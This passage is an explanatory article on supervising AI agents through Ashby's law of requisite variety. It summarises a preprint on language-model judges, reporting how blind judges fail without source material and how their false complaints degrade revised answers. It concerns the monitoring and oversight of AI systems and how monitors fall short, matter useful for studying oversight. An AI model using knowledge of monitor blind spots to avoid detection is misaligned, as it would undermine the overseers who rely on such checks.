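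Two of Chin and colleagues' requirements go further than the cybernetic results. First, they require a control loop, which is unnecessary where passive protection, such as the tortoise's shell, is enough. Second, they count physical power as part of requisite variety, while Ashby counted only different responses. A heater with 100 settings has plenty of variety in Ashby's sense, but no setting will warm a house if the heater is too weak. In Ashby's table, that weakness would appear in the outcomes, not in the number of columns.

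The law is also relevant to whether a single audit is enough to supervise an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps. Suppose an agent takes one of eight paths each day, all equally likely to an auditor and each calling for a different response. That adds 3 bits of uncertainty a day, or about 1,100 bits a year. An audit that ends before the agent makes its choices cannot show which path the agent has taken, so a supervisor who relies only on the audit has no current information for choosing a response.

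Audits can still help. An auditor may discover habits that make the agent's choices more predictable, or add a restriction that works on every path. For example, an agent without access to a bank account cannot make an unauthorised payment from it. The auditor may also find that the agent responds safely to new situations, just as an engineer can test an air-conditioner and then leave it to regulate a room. The case for continuous supervision therefore holds only if the agent makes new choices that call for different responses, and neither the agent nor its restrictions already deal with them. These are factual claims about a particular agent, so the argument applies Ashby's law to that agent and does not prove that one audit can never be enough.

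### A judge without the source

Supervising a fast machine may require another machine. Many developers use one language model, known as a judge, to check whether another's output is acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested what information such a judge needs. Their study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and all three work for the company Hosho.

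In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it was given only this answer, but flagged it when it was also given the passages, because one of them gave the cost as $100 to $300 per square foot.

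Kumar and colleagues used seven public test collections to compare a "blind" judge with an "informed" one. Both judges were the same model with the same prompt, but the informed judge also received the material the output had to be consistent with, such as a news article or an instruction. One test used 1,100 claims, half of which were supported by a source document. The models used as judges were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

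Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of faulty claims that the judge flags and the share of sound claims that it does not flag. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column of the table converts the scores into bits, assuming that the judge is equally likely to misjudge a faulty claim and a sound one.

| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy of the three judges | Information about each claim |
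|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.01 to 0.02 bits |
| The claim and the source document | 0.775 to 0.795 | 0.23 to 0.27 bits |

The best blind judge did much worse than the worst informed one, although the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. A better judge still cannot find a contradiction between a claim and a document without the document or the same facts from another source. Even with the document, about three-quarters of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remained.

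On news summaries, giving the judge the source article mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, the judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the sound ones. With it, the judge flagged only 31% of the sound sentences and slightly less than 93% of the faulty ones. The benefit was much smaller for some other material. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. In two sets of translations from English, the judge found fewer errors with the source than without it.

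One of the study's headline figures depends on the scoring method. The judge appeared to find 40% more of the errors that people had marked in a set of answers with passages than without, when another language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. The advantage disappeared under a stricter rule based on quoted text, because the blind judge quoted so much text that it received credit for almost every error. The result for the 1,100 claims does not have this problem, since people had already labelled each claim as supported or unsupported.

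### Which information helps

Giving the judge more material did not always help. When Kumar and colleagues gave it a source for a different question, it found more of the marked errors but raised 20.9 false alarms per sound answer, compared with 12.4 for the blind judge. With the right source, it raised 7.5.

A correct model answer helped on some tasks and did harm on others. The next table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy in two cases.

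| What the judge received besides the output | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor model answer | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Model answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

There are many good ways to summarise an article, so a sound sentence may have no counterpart in the reference summary. The judge tended to flag such sentences even when it also had the article that supported them. This problem does not arise for questions with a single correct answer.

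The judge also found 98% as many errors when given only the three sentences nearest to each claim, 11% of the source text, as when given all of it. This fits the mapping in Conant and Ashby's theorem, under which a regulator can ignore differences that do not change the right response. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per sound answer, so the shorter text missed the target that Kumar and colleagues had set in advance.

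They describe a judge that receives only the output as an error-controlled regulator, but the comparison is imperfect. A thermostat can measure how far the bath is from its target temperature, whereas a judge without the passages or the instruction often has no target to compare the output with, so it cannot reliably detect the error. Its failures therefore have a simpler and better explanation than Ashby's proof that error control must be imperfect. The judge has to give the same verdict on two outputs that look the same to it, even if one contradicts its source and the other doesn't.

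### Acting on a bad report

A developer can feed a judge's complaints back to the first model and ask it to revise its answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as length or format. There were 1,664 requirements in total. The blind judge received neither the instruction nor a list of the requirements, but the first model still had the instruction when it revised its response.

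Before revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements. After one round of revision based on the blind judge's reports, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise without a report, they met 87%. With the reports, the model fixed no more failures than it did without them, and the reports led it to break many more requirements that it had already met.

| Instruction to the model | Requirements fixed | Requirements broken |
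|---|---|---|
| Revise, with no report | 98 | 56 |
| Revise according to the blind judge's report | 90 | 331 |

The high starting score explains much of the damage. Of the 1,664 requirements, about 1,400 were already met and about 266 were not. Acting on the blind judge's reports, the model fixed about a third of the unmet requirements but broke 24% of the met ones, when breaking more than 6.4% was enough to lower the score. Noisy readings did harm in the same way when a controller used them to correct a bit that was usually right already.

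In a test on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% in the first round, then to 71% and 68% in the next two. When the model acted only on the judge's most serious complaint, the loss in one round was about 60% smaller.

In practice, a judge usually receives the user's request, even if it does not receive the rules in a separate set of instructions. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they gave the judge the request without its requirements on format, length and the like. One round of revision still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

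The results on two other tasks were less clear. The next table shows the percentage of requirements met or questions answered correctly after one round, with Gemini as the judge. In the last row, the model received a report from the program or answer key used for scoring, so it contained no false complaints.

| Report to the model | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
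| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| None, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From the program or answer key | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On factual questions, a blind report did about as much harm as no report. On arithmetic, merely telling the model to revise was by far the worst option, perhaps because it led the model to change correct answers. The claim that blind feedback is worse than none therefore holds only for the instructions, where the informed judge's gain over no report was also too small to establish that its reports helped.

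Longer reports were not necessarily more useful. In another test with the instructions, the share of requirements met rose by 5.9 percentage points with no report and by the same amount with written comments. A score from 1 to 5 could carry at most 2.3 bits, but the share rose by 3.6 points with it, compared with only 1.3 points with a list of the requirements that the judge considered unmet. With a correct list from the checking program, the share rose by 7.4 points.

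This is compatible with Ashby's law, because a long list of mistaken complaints can carry very little information about the real faults. The law sets a limit, but it did not let Kumar and colleagues predict which report would work best.

### How the predictions fared

Before running most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable statements, each with a numerical standard for success. They tested 81 of them.

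| Result | Number of statements |
|---|---|
| Met its standard | 32 |
| Fell short, but not badly enough to count as a failure under the rule set in advance | 28 |
| Failed under that rule | 18 |
| Showed a clear effect in the opposite direction | 3 |

Fifty results went in the predicted direction, 18 went in the opposite direction, and 13 showed no effect. Most of the quantitative predictions from cybernetic theory failed. For example, Kumar and colleagues expected a blind judge to do worse on factual answers without the question, but its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. They also expected a judge to do better on long documents if it first restated the source, but its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665. They base their practical advice on the measurements instead of the theory.

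After their prediction about the instruction task failed, they formed a new explanation, that reports help more when fewer of their complaints are false. They then correctly predicted the order of three kinds of report on each of the other two tasks. The explanation is sensible, but these results are weak evidence for it. Three items can appear in only six orders, so a random guess would be right one time in six on each task. One of the three reports was also free of false complaints by design, which made part of the result almost certain.

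Readers cannot check when the predictions were made, because the records were in a private repository without an outside timestamp. Kumar and colleagues had also collected some of the data before they wrote the first prediction, though they identify those results. They did not adjust their statistics for the large number of comparisons, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

They ran the repetitions themselves. When they replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, blind reports again lowered the score on all three tasks, although the drop on arithmetic could have been chance. Informed reports now raised the score on all three, by 7 percentage points on instructions, 16 on factual questions and 6 on arithmetic. Two further runs gave results in the same directions. The benefit from informed reports therefore depended heavily on which judge wrote them.

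The models that revised the answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, were small. A more capable model might reject a false complaint when it can check the instruction, in which case a blind judge would do less harm. An independent group could test this by giving the same blind reports to models of different sizes and counting how many correct answers each model makes incorrect.
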